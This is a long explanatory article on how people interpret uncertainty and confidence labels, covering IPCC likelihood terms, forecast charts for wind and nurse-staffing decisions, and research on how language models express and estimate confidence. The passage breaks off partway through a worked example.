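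The largest study, published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2014, covered 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Verma, Howgego and Padma put the total at more than 10,000 people. One sentence in the study said that heat waves and heavy rain would very likely keep becoming more frequent. "Very likely" officially means a chance above 90%, but according to Fordham University, only a small minority gave a figure in that range, and the vast majority put it at around 70%. "Very unlikely" should mean less than 10%, but Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) gives the public's average reading as 41%.

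Readers therefore take the terms at both ends of the scale to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intends. The error matters most for the panel's firmest findings. For example, a town council that would pay for flood defences only if the risk were above 80% would build them if it understood "very likely" in the official sense, but not if it understood the term as readers usually do.

An average reading of 41% for "very unlikely" can mislead, because errors near the end of a scale can go in only one direction. If 60 readers in a hundred took the phrase as 5% and the other 40 took it as 95%, the average would be 41% even though most had understood it. That explanation is improbable here, since FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that only 27% of readings across the terms tested fell within the official ranges. Readers still differ a good deal. Juanchich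 (2020) cites earlier work in which some people read "unlikely" as a 5% chance and others as 50%.

Some participants in the 2014 study saw each term's numerical range printed beside it in the sentence. The share of readings within the official ranges rose from 27% to 40%, and people distinguished the terms more clearly. Fordham University reports that the share doubled for the most extreme terms. Readings of those terms had the most room to improve, partly because the ranges are so narrow. A person answering at random would land inside the range for "likely" about a third of the time, but inside the range for "very likely" only a tenth of the time. The benefit held across the samples, so it isn't specific to English.

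Still, 60% of readings fell outside the printed range, and misunderstanding probably doesn't explain all of them. Someone who sees "very likely (greater than 90%)" and answers 70% may have understood the panel and disagreed with it. One of the researchers told reporters that people let their opinions colour their perceptions, and the link with ideology in the American sample also suggests this. If so, printed numbers can clarify what a word means, but they can't do much for a reader who doesn't believe the forecast. The experiments measured how people interpreted the terms, not what they decided, so they don't show whether the 13-percentage-point increase in correct readings would lead to better decisions.

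Word choice may also affect belief. A University of Essex survey of more than 4,000 UK residents, described in *How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust* (2025), found that some of the panel's terms made people think that scientists were divided and that predictions were extreme or implausible.

### What specialists read

The panel also hoped that common guidance would help its own authors. IPCC (2010), a report of the meeting that drafted the note, says that the same terms vary in meaning across disciplines and languages, and that guidance can reduce the confusion.

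For *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed IPCC authors from a range of fields. Physical scientists knew the IPCC's guidance on uncertainty terms better than the other experts and followed it more often. The experts' confidence ratings rose more with the strength of the evidence than with the degree of agreement, though the guidance gives neither priority. The probability ranges they attached to the likelihood terms only partly matched the official ones. Their ranges were wider when a term came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence", and wider for terms inside real IPCC sentences than for terms on their own.

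Widening the range when confidence is low is strictly a mistake, because "likely" means 66–100% at any confidence level, but it is a sensible response to being told that the evidence is weak. Participants in Irwin and Mandel's experiments on intelligence reports mostly did something worse, moving the whole estimate up or down with the confidence label. The climate experts who write the reports seem to have worked out for themselves how to use a confidence level, because their guidance doesn't explain it. Other readers can't be expected to arrive at the same use.

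### Do authors apply the scales consistently?

Critics have complained since the fifth assessment that authors use the uncertainty terms inconsistently. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?*, a 2020 study of the panel's special reports, counted uses of the terms and interviewed some of the reports' authors. It found that the same authors chose different language in the chapters than in the summaries for policymakers, which are much more widely read. Janzwood attributes the inconsistency to two fundamentally different interpretations of how confidence and likelihood fit together. The note's inconsistent treatment of "likely (medium confidence)" makes this explanation plausible.

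Dethier (2023) points out in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* that the panel calculates some likelihoods with frequentist statistics, which describe how a method would perform over many repetitions, and others with Bayesian statistics, which give a degree of belief in the finding itself. Neither interpretation fits all of them. Dethier concludes that an IPCC likelihood expresses only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis, according to whichever method produced the score. On that view, two findings labelled "very likely" may not be equally safe to bet on, and readers can't tell from the label whether they are.

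The guidance doesn't guarantee that a given body of evidence will always produce the same label, and it relies on the traceable account to let readers check how a team reached its rating. It also suggests that team members write down their own assessments before discussion, because groups tend to converge and become overconfident. The traceable account is a reasonable safeguard for specialists with time to read the chapter, but it doesn't help people who see only the summary. The accounts may also be inadequate. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, 2026) states that applying the framework often leads to confidence statements based on expert judgement "rather than a transparent and replicable process". Mastrandrea, who led the writing of the 2010 note, is a co-author. The paper proposes grounding confidence in systematic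 reviews, which search for and grade studies by a published method, at least for evidence on how well climate policies have worked.

That proposal has not replaced the old rules. IPCC's *Background material* (2026) still cites the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements in the seventh assessment. A steering committee wrote the document for a workshop in February, and the panel has not endorsed it. The workshop aimed partly to recommend ways to strengthen uncertainty assessments. Authors are not waiting for the result. Drafting was well under way by October, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), even though governments had failed for the sixth time to agree when to publish.

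### What AI forecasts can borrow

A fixed key, with the numbers printed beside the words every time they appear, is the easiest practice to copy. A link to a glossary is a poor substitute, because Budescu's first volunteers misread the terms even with the guidelines available. An AI system that writes "likely" with no number leaves the reader to guess whether it is using the American range, the climate range or one of its own. If the system has already computed a figure, it should print it. When there is enough information, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range, such as 90–95%, to any of their own terms.

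The rule against using "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know" is also worth copying, since a 50% figure alone doesn't show whether it is based on any research.

The confidence scale is less suited to AI-generated forecasts. When the panel writes "high confidence", a team of specialists has weighed the literature and defended its rating to outsiders. A report can take three to four years to produce. In their joint review of one volume of the last assessment, experts and governments submitted 32,000 comments, and the authors had to answer each one. An AI system can print the same two words in seconds. Running the system ten times and counting how often its answers agree would not be an adequate substitute, because the panel's idea of robust evidence requires independent lines of evidence, and ten runs of one model draw on the same training data.

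The workshop paper goes further and lists assigning confidence or likelihood ratings among the things that AI "cannot do", treating this as an inherent limit of the systems. Its evidence for this is weaker, as it cites research in which general-purpose language models tended to be overconfident and specialised ones had difficulty capturing the reasoning behind the panel's ratings. These shortcomings were measured in particular models, and newer ones may not share them. The paper is more persuasive when it notes that the ratings draw on expert knowledge that may not yet have been published, which a model working from published text would lack.

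Forecasts from AI systems can often be checked sooner than the panel's. Many climate projections run to the end of the century, so nobody can yet check how often the "very likely" ones come true. A system that forecasts interest rates or elections can have hundreds of settled questions within a year or so, and its developers can use them to test whether its high-confidence forecasts are right more often than its low-confidence ones.

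## Forecast charts with a confidence label: power cuts and nurse rosters

Unlike the climate experiments, *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) measured what people decided. The study gave members of the public a wind forecast, a statement of the forecasters' confidence and a small amount of money to win or lose.

The three experiments had 923 participants, according to the abstract (the separate samples add up to 922). The researchers registered their predictions and analysis in advance. Each participant played the operator of an electricity grid in a wildfire-prone area. Strong wind can blow trees onto power lines and start fires, so utilities in places like California sometimes cut the power as a precaution.

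### The break-even point

Each chart showed the wind speed over the past hour and a forecast for the next hour, drawn as a line with a shaded band around it. The band was a 50% interval, covering the middle half of the simulated outcomes. Participants chose whether to leave a circuit on or shut it off before the wind could exceed 50 miles per hour.

A correct choice earned 5 cents. Shutting off the circuit cost 2 cents whatever happened, and leaving it on in dangerous wind lost 10 cents. If p is the chance of dangerous wind, the average earnings in cents are:

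Leave on: 5(1 − p) − 10p = 5 − 15p

Shut off: 5p − 2

The two are equal when 20p = 7, or p = 35%. Shutting off the circuit is better only when the chance is higher than that.

No chart showed a chance of danger between 25% and 50%, so there was always a clear best choice. A quarter of outcomes lie above the top edge of a 50% interval, so at a 25% chance of danger the band just touched the 50-mile line. At a 50% chance, the band rose well above the line. Participants could therefore choose correctly every time, without any algebra, by shutting off the circuit whenever the band went over the line.

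### What the label changed

In the first experiment, 296 people each saw 36 charts. A third of the charts had no label, and the rest had a line of text underneath saying the forecasters' confidence was low or high. The last column of the table shows how the "low" label changed the odds of a shut-off, compared with no label.

| Chance of dangerous wind | Leave on (average, cents) | Shut off (average, cents) | Effect of "low" on the odds of a shut-off |
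|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +5.00 | −2.00 | no clear change |
| 5% | +4.25 | −1.75 | no clear change |
| 25% | +1.25 | −0.75 | up 84% |
| 50% | −2.50 | +0.50 | down 26% |
| 75% | −6.25 | +1.75 | down 42% |
| 95% | −9.25 | +2.75 | no clear change |

A participant who would shut off the circuit half the time at a 25% chance of danger would do so about 65% of the time if the forecast had a low-confidence label. At a 75% chance, the same label would lower a participant's shut-off rate from 80% to 70%. A high-confidence label made no clear difference except at a 95% chance, where it raised the odds of a shut-off by about 70%.

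Low confidence thus made people more cautious below the break-even point and less cautious above it. Fygenson and colleagues conclude that it made participants less certain which action the forecast supported, and advise designers that it can "temper" readers' decisions. "Temper" is a fair description for the 25% charts but a generous one for the 75% charts, where the label led more people to leave the power on even though dangerous wind was three times as likely as not.

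The label stopped mattering at the extremes, but its estimated effect was at least as large at 75% as at 50%. The researchers had expected the effect to be largest close to the break-even point. A wrong choice also costs more at 75%, an average of 8 cents compared with 3 at 50%.

### Was it rational to respond?

The researchers fixed the outcomes beforehand to match the charts, regardless of the confidence label, so wind exceeded the limit in a quarter of the 25% cases. A participant who switched to the worse choice because of a low-confidence label gave up an average of 2 cents at 25%, 3 cents at 50% and 8 cents at 75%. Participants could not learn this during the experiment because they saw only their total bonus, at the end.

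Judged by the payoffs, then, the response was a mistake. It was not clearly unreasonable, though, because outside a laboratory "low confidence" usually means that the chart may be wrong. Suppose a reader gives a low-confidence chart half the weight and gives the other half to a guess about how often the wind gets dangerous. If the chart shows a 25% chance and the guess is 50%, the combined estimate is 37.5%, and the reader should shut off the circuit. If the chart shows 50% and the guess is 10%, the estimate is 30%, and the reader should leave it on.

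Either reader is being consistent, but one person can't consistently do both. The 50% chart is more alarming than the 25% chart whatever the reader guesses, so it makes no sense to shut off the circuit for the milder forecast and leave it on for the worse one. The published averages could show both changes because different participants made different guesses, or because the label left people unsure and they chose more at random.

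These participants had to act at once on calibrated charts, a situation where decision theorists call a confidence level redundant. The experiment shows that people will use a confidence label even when it can't help them. It doesn't test situations where the label should be most useful, such as when an operator could wait twenty minutes for an update.

### Blankets for alpacas

The idea came from an earlier study, *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021), which ran two experiments with 90 people each. Participants managed a virtual budget for protecting alpacas in Peru from the cold. In the first experiment, each forecast showed the night's possible low temperatures as a pile of 20 dots, each representing a 5% chance. Sending blankets cost $1,000, and failing to send them on a freezing night cost $6,000, so sending them was cheaper on average whenever the chance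 of freezing was above one in six.

Here, participants were more cautious when the stated confidence was lower. Without a label, they took somewhat more risk than the payoffs justified, and with a "low confidence" label they took somewhat less. The second experiment also varied the spread of the dots, and both a wider spread and lower confidence made people more cautious. Padilla and colleagues recommended that forecasters state their confidence whenever possible.

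The alpaca study doesn't really contradict the later one. For the first experiment, Padilla and colleagues used a statistical model that assumes a label shifts the odds of sending blankets by the same amount at every temperature, so it couldn't detect whether a label encourages caution on mild nights and discourages it on cold ones. The comparison with unlabelled forecasts is also weak, because participants always saw those first. Participants were more cautious even with a "high confidence" label than with no label, but this may have come from practice or from the mere mention of confidence. The comparisons among the three labels are sounder, since those forecasts came in random order.

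### The trouble with "medium"

For their second and third experiments, Fygenson and colleagues dropped the unlabelled charts and added "medium" confidence. Low and high labels shifted choices in the same directions as before. Choices under medium rarely differed from those under high when the chance of danger was 5% or 25%, and only sometimes differed at 50% or 75%. They conclude that a middle level may add clutter without clear benefit, although they had made no prediction about it and want finer tests. In the alpaca study, by contrast, results for medium fell between those for low and high and differed from both.

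Even so, a "medium" label would probably have little effect. "High" hardly changed behaviour compared with no label, which suggests that people assume a forecast is sound unless warned. "Low" is a warning, but "medium" gives them no obvious reason to act differently. With only two actions available, a middle level also matters only to people who are already close to switching. If most labels are "moderate", as the paper released by ODNI found in US intelligence reports, readers may usually see the label that is least useful to them.

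### Icons, colours and fog

The second experiment, with 314 people, compared text alone with text plus an icon. The third, with 312, altered the forecast band itself. Both showed confidence through colour (red for low, yellow for medium, green for high) and transparency. The second also used blur, but blurring the band in the third would have made it look wider and so changed the apparent risk. The researchers instead surrounded the band with a grey "fog" that got darker as confidence fell.

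The blurred icons, the transparent bands and both uses of colour changed choices in much the same way as plain text. The transparent icons and the fog had a stronger effect. The ratio of the odds of a shut-off under low confidence to the odds under high confidence was about 2.5 times as large with the transparent icons as with text, and about 1.9 times as large with the fog.

Fygenson and colleagues describe these two designs as strengthening the effect of confidence below the break-even point and weakening it above. In their best-fitting model, a design changes the gap between low and high confidence by the same amount at every level of risk, so both results can be described more simply as one general shift towards caution. Text alone made people more cautious at 25% and less cautious at 75%, and the shift adds to the first effect and cancels some of the second.

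Participants' ratings may explain why the fog had this effect. They rated it a less natural sign of uncertainty than the blurred icons and a more natural sign of danger, perhaps because low confidence had the darkest edge. The colours also suggested danger far more strongly than text did. This is a worry for traffic-light confidence labels, because a red band on a 5% forecast is supposed to mean "don't rely on this", but a reader could easily take it to mean "strong wind is coming". However, people made similar choices with colour and with text, so there is no direct evidence that the confusion affected decisions.

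Text is the easiest option to produce, and these results give publishers no strong reason to replace it. The width of the band may deserve more thought. Fygenson and colleagues cite earlier work on a similar task in which people chose more cautiously when shown a 95% band than when shown a 50% band of the same forecast. In other earlier work, experienced grid operators responded to different displays much as the public did, but tolerated far less risk overall.

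### Specialists with an AI forecast

Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a forecast display on 16 prospective users at one hospital. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, who draw up the rosters, and four were nurses. A prototype AI system forecast a ward's care demand and unplanned staff absences over the next 30 days.

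This display had no label for how well founded the forecast was. It showed uncertainty as a 95% band, a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The confidence the researchers measured was participants' confidence in their own decisions. Every participant used three versions of the chart. The score in the last column averages three questions about the forecast, such as which days needed a change of staffing. Missing a day or wrongly choosing one lowers the score.

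| Version | Confidence in own decisions (1–7) | Chart-reading score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast line only | 5.00 | 0.81 |
| Line and uncertainty band | 3.94 | 0.79 |
| Line, band and record of past forecasts | 4.44 | 0.80 |

Adding the band lowered participants' confidence by about a point (p = 0.006), but they read the forecast about as well as before. Confidence partly recovered with the version that showed past forecasts, which did not differ significantly from either of the others. Everyone saw that version last, so the recovery may reflect practice. One participant reported feeling a little more confident "by the third time".

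Higher scores did not come with higher confidence. The estimated link was negative but not significant (p = 0.232), which alone would prove little with 16 people. But the margin of error makes a strong positive link unlikely, since going from a score of 0 to a score of 1 might change confidence by anything from roughly −4 to +1 points. The score measures only how well people read the charts, not whether their rosters would have worked.

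People had trouble judging uncertainty from the band. They scored 0.94 or more when asked which days needed action, but only 0.28 to 0.50 when asked which days were the most or least uncertain. Many looked for the band's highest or lowest point instead of its width. A note explaining that a wider band meant a less certain forecast did not solve this problem.

The tasks were different, which may help explain why members of the public could use a band and hospital specialists could not. The wind forecast participants only had to see whether the band crossed a line, whereas the hospital staff had to compare its width on different days. The wind participants had also passed comprehension checks before they started, while experience in planning rosters doesn't necessarily include practice in reading statistical charts.

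### Is lower confidence a harm or a correction?

Rollwagen and colleagues treat the drop in confidence as a drawback of the display, and warn that showing uncertainty may be counterproductive without careful support. But a line with no band makes a 30-day forecast look more exact than it is, so planners who feel less sure once they see the band may only be correcting a false impression.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations made participants more confident but no more accurate. Their accuracy was 49.8% before the explanations and 48.8% after, while the AI system's own past accuracy was about 76%. In the hospital study, brief explanations of the system's roster suggestions changed neither confidence nor acceptance, which was about 4.5 out of 6 with or without them. Eye tracking showed that the explanations drew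 attention away from the roster itself, whose typical share of viewing time fell from 71% to 64%. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the explanations reassured people and took the place of checking.

A loss of confidence counts as a correction only if it occurs where the forecast is uncertain. If the forecast has a narrow band for Tuesday and a wide one for Thursday, a planner who understands the bands stays confident about Tuesday and keeps a spare nurse available on Thursday. Someone who merely feels uneasy might pay for a spare nurse on both days or ignore the forecast altogether.

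The hospital study collected one confidence rating for each version of the chart, so it can't show which days people had doubts about. But most participants could not tell which days were uncertain, so their doubts are unlikely to have fallen on the right ones. There was also no correct level of doubt for them to reach, because the researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the tasks. On this evidence, the drop in confidence looks more like confusion than correction, though a larger study with real forecasts and a rating for each day could change that. Hedged wording may have a similar effect. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research in which hedged answers lowered users' confidence and their acceptance of advice without making users more accurate.

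Several participants understood that some days were uncertain but did not know what to do about it. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another's answer was to plan a reserve of staff for days when absences were hard to predict.

### What designers are told to do

Apple and Google both advise designers to turn confidence into something a user can act on. Apple tells developers to express it as a suggestion where they can, such as waiting for a better air fare, and otherwise to consider categories such as "high chance" and "low chance". It makes an exception for fields where people expect numbers, including weather and polling. In *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of its guidebook on designing AI products, Google PAIR allows high, medium and low categories but asks designers to state what the user should do in each. It also asks them to test whether showing confidence helps at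 all.

The hospital results support this advice, and Rollwagen and colleagues similarly suggest text warnings above a threshold, worked examples, and staffing advice attached to the uncertain days. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (Zhao and Xu, 2025) sets out the older, more general principle that a system should communicate when its predictions are uncertain. The band did that, but most of the people looking at it still could not find the uncertain days.

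Giving an instruction is riskier than giving a probability, because the right action depends on what the user stands to lose. In the wind experiment, "leave the circuit on" is good advice at a 25% chance of danger. If a missed danger cost 50 cents instead of 10, the break-even point would fall from 35% to about 12%, and the same advice would be wrong. Designers of a ticket app can assume that nearly all users want a low fare, but when a forecasting system has many kinds of user, their thresholds may differ. Such a system should therefore print the probability beside any advice and state the costs the advice assumes. Microsoft sensibly recommends showing such numbers with no more precision than the system's performance supports.

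Apple also advises developers to generally avoid showing results when confidence is low. That works for music recommendations, because users are unlikely to miss one that isn't shown. In a staffing forecast, a blank Thursday could mean either that an ordinary day is forecast or that confidence was too low to show a forecast, and the two call for different plans.

Apple's most important advice is that developers should not show confidence values if they don't know how those values relate to the quality of the results. In the wind experiments, people changed their decisions in response to labels that had no connection with the outcomes. An AI system that prints "low confidence" without a tested link to its error rate could have the same effect, and its users would have no easy way to notice.

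None of these displays showed users what would change the forecast, although a suggested action could easily include it. The planner's chart could read: "Keep one nurse in reserve on Thursday. Check again on Wednesday at noon, and release the reserve if nobody has called in sick." A ward manager could follow that without interpreting the width of a band.

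## Chatbots that state their confidence: what people infer

A chatbot's answer usually comes without a confidence label, so readers judge its reliability from its tone, its length and phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Researchers have mostly studied these cues with exam and trivia questions, which they can grade immediately, rather than with forecasts. In these studies, "confidence" means the probability that an answer is right.

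*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probability that a language model assigned to its own answers with the probability that people assigned to them after reading the model's explanation. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study (UC Irvine, 2025).

### Two gaps between model and reader

GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini gave short answers to 336 trivia questions. The researchers recorded each model's internal probability for its answer, then had it write an explanation. Then 301 people each read 40 answers, without seeing the internal probabilities, and estimated the chance that each was right.

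The study measured calibration error as the average distance between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. The invented record of 80 forecasts in the first section has four equal groups with distances of 0, 0, 10 and 10 percentage points, so its calibration error is 0.05. The *calibration gap* is the difference between the readers' calibration error and the model's.

To measure discrimination, the researchers paired every right answer with every wrong one and counted how often the right one had the higher confidence. Suppose a reader gives two right answers 90% and 70%, and two wrong answers 80% and 40%. The right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four pairs, so the score is 0.75. Guessing would score 0.5. The *discrimination gap* is the difference between the model's score and the readers'.

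| | Model's internal probability | Readers, ordinary explanation | Readers, wording matched to probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Discrimination, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Discrimination, PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Discrimination, GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

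Readers of ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the model's internal probabilities distinguished the two fairly well. People who rated themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better.

Readers also overestimated how often the models were right, especially on the exam questions, but some of this may have been reasonable. The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which made the sets unusually hard. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the chosen questions right, compared with 85% of the larger sample. Someone who assumed a chatbot is usually right would look more overconfident in this experiment than in ordinary use. This effect can't explain the discrimination gap, which depends only on how readers ranked the answers.

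### Longer explanations and matched wording

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the models' internal probabilities. They also varied the length. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest version had about nine words and gave no reasons.

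Readers' confidence rose with each step in the chatbot's wording from "not sure" to "sure". It also rose with the length of the explanation, but the extra text did not help them judge the answers. Their discrimination between correct and incorrect answers averaged 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements.

The last column of the table shows a simulation in which the researchers kept only the cases where the wording happened to suit the internal probability. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as suitable up to 65% and "sure" above 75%. Selecting cases this way closed between about a third and two-thirds of the discrimination gap, depending on the model.

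Nobody in the study used a chatbot whose wording reliably followed its internal probability. The researchers also picked the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which inflates the method's results. But the improvement doesn't depend entirely on that choice. GPT-3.5's readers still averaged 0.65 for discrimination across all the cut-offs tried, compared with 0.59 for ordinary explanations.

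Matched wording helped participants judge the model's answers, but it didn't make their own answers to the exam questions more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply a better one. Participants chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on those questions. Matched wording might help more when a reader can look something up or postpone a decision.

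A chatbot's explanation of its doubt can also mislead. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. When asked to explain why it was not sure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A model can produce a reason for doubt on request, so a plausible reason, or a plausible invalidation condition, is weak evidence of a real flaw.

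### Where a confidence figure comes from

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) sorts methods for estimating a model's confidence into three groups: reading the probabilities of the words it generates, comparing its repeated answers, and asking it to rate its own confidence.

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). For a multiple-choice question, a developer can read the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to 1. If they are 0.42, 0.18, 0.06 and 0.04, which total 0.70, the model's confidence in A is 0.42 / 0.70, or 60%. For short answers, Steyvers and colleagues showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the model's confidence.

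This method requires access to the model's internal probabilities, and it works better for short answers than for prose. In a paragraph about interest rates, a low probability for the word "cut" may only mean that the model could as easily have used "reduce". The figures can also be too high or too low. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were overconfident on the exam questions, while GPT-4o mini was somewhat underconfident on the trivia.

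The second method is to ask a model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computer science course had collected from GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions. One test was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the GPQA results. Only 52% of those high-agreement answers were right, compared with 48% of all its majority answers and about 35% of those with lower agreement. GPT-4.1 mini's answers were less consistent and slightly more accurate.

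GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, but Ding found a similar pattern in a smaller check on newer Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a corresponding error rate of 20%. Ding warns that some questions may have faulty answer keys, which would make the models look worse than they are.

Comparing answers from different models won't catch every error, because models can make the same mistakes. On the 14 questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 10 times, about twice as often as chance would predict. A model may also repeat an answer partly because of its position in the list. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini chose the last option only about 15% of the time, even after Ding shuffled the answers.

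On easier tests, agreement among a model's repeated answers looks more reliable but still misses the errors. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score (2026)* reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97% of the questions right on an official 77-question American law school admission test. When leading models made errors, they usually gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts. Answers that agreed were nearly always right, but only because nearly every answer was right. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong (2026)* cites research in which agreement-based detectors did worse than chance on repeated errors, which is nearly inevitable because they treat repetition as a sign that an answer is right.

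The third method, asking the model how confident it is, is the simplest. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models' confidence ratings averaged 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations. Newer models still give high ratings. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova had five models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judge 997 claims submitted to Lenz, a fact-checking company that Jordanov runs. The models rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 for 76% of the verdicts, but all five agreed on only 37% of the claims.

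Many of those disagreements were between "true" and "mostly true", though 3% of the claims received both "true" and "false". The study had no answer key, so it couldn't measure how often a confident verdict was wrong. The confidence ratings were somewhat informative, because the models' verdicts matched far more often on claims where all five gave high ratings.

Ding compared the three methods on 50 of the science questions, using GPT-4.1 mini, and scored how closely each method's confidence tracked being right, from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link). Agreement scored 0.31, ratings 0.21 and the internal probability of "true" 0.19. With only 50 questions, those differences are too small to rank the methods. Calibration error was at least 0.30 for each method alone but fell to 0.13 when Ding combined them. Combining methods looks promising, but a developer would still have to test the combination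 on the kind of question the system will be used for.

### Two debaters who both expect to win

A model's confidence in its own performance can also rise during a conversation without good reason. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) arranged 60 policy debates among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. After each of three speeches, each model privately estimated its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two estimates should add up to about 100%.

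The models' average estimate of their chance of winning was 73% after the opening speeches and 83% after the final ones. In 62% of the debates, both sides finished at 75% or more. The average should stay near 50%, because if one model is strong enough to justify a high estimate, its opponent's estimate should be low.

The ten-point rise is a separate error. Under the averaging rule for revised forecasts, bad news for some debaters should have offset good news for others, but the average rose even though every model had read its opponent's arguments.

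Some of the optimism may come from the task, since the prompts told each model to argue one side. Human college debaters in an earlier study also put their chances of winning at 65% on average. But when the models debated copies of themselves and the researchers told them their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average confidence still rose from 50% to 57%. These models are old, and newer ones may do better. Even so, developers might do well to get a forecast's confidence figure from a fresh run that has not argued for that forecast.

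### "I'm not sure, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how hedging phrases affect trust, agreement and accuracy. In the study, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could search the internet. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an invented AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. Two of those three groups saw a hedge on half the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate that an answer was wrong.

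| | AI, no hedges | AI, "I'm not sure, but" | AI, "It's not clear, but" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Same answer as the AI | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Correct final answers | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |

The first-person hedge lowered people's confidence, willingness to use the system and agreement with it, but raised accuracy by nine percentage points. The impersonal hedge had no statistically significant effect on any of these measures compared with no hedges. Neither hedge changed people's ratings of the system's general trustworthiness.

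Kim and colleagues attribute the gain from random warnings to people accepting fewer wrong answers. People in the first-person group were about as accurate on answers without a hedge (74%) as on those with one (76%), which suggests the phrase made them warier of the whole system. Wariness was useful because the search engine was right only half the time. People with no AI did just as well. A more accurate system would leave fewer errors to catch, so the gain would probably be smaller.

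Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people similar medical questions, and again half of the AI's answers were wrong. This time the confidence figures came from a real model, GPT-4o mini, and the researchers did not select them for quality. One group saw a single score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each reasoning step, and a third saw darker shading on less probable words.

| Display | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Confidence in own answers (1–5) | Same answer as the AI | Correct final answers |
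|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 3.58 | 4.25 | 67% | 66% |
| One score | 3.50 | 4.09 | 66% | 62% |
| Score for each step | 3.44 | 3.96 | 67% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 3.62 | 4.16 | 73% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly changed people's confidence in the AI's answers or the accuracy of people's own answers. Shaded words increased agreement with the AI, while the other two displays made people less sure of their own answers. Scores for each step also led people to check less often. They opened a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%.

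Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step scores were clear enough for people to judge reliability without outside sources. If so, the scores should have helped people reject wrong answers, but accuracy did not improve. The scores seem to have replaced some checking without being an adequate substitute for it.

The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had models answer exam questions in five languages and include a phrase about certainty in each answer. GPT-4o was wrong 15% of the time when it used a phrase of near-total certainty, only somewhat less than its overall error rate of about 22%. The error rate for these confident answers was 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin.

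In a second experiment, bilingual people saw the opening words of an AI's answer to a hard geography question and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers routinely hedge, so a phrase like "I think" is a weaker warning in Japanese. The experiment did not measure trust or accuracy.

The certainty an AI displays can also affect how confident people are in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations (2026)*, participants were about a quarter of a point more confident, on a seven-point scale, when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. The type of explanation made no difference to their confidence.

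### Can a wrong confidence level be worse than none?

Apple advises against showing untested confidence values, out of a reasonable concern that people who see "95%" may not check an answer they might have checked if no figure were shown.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. A user has time to check 40 of the answers and corrects any errors they find.

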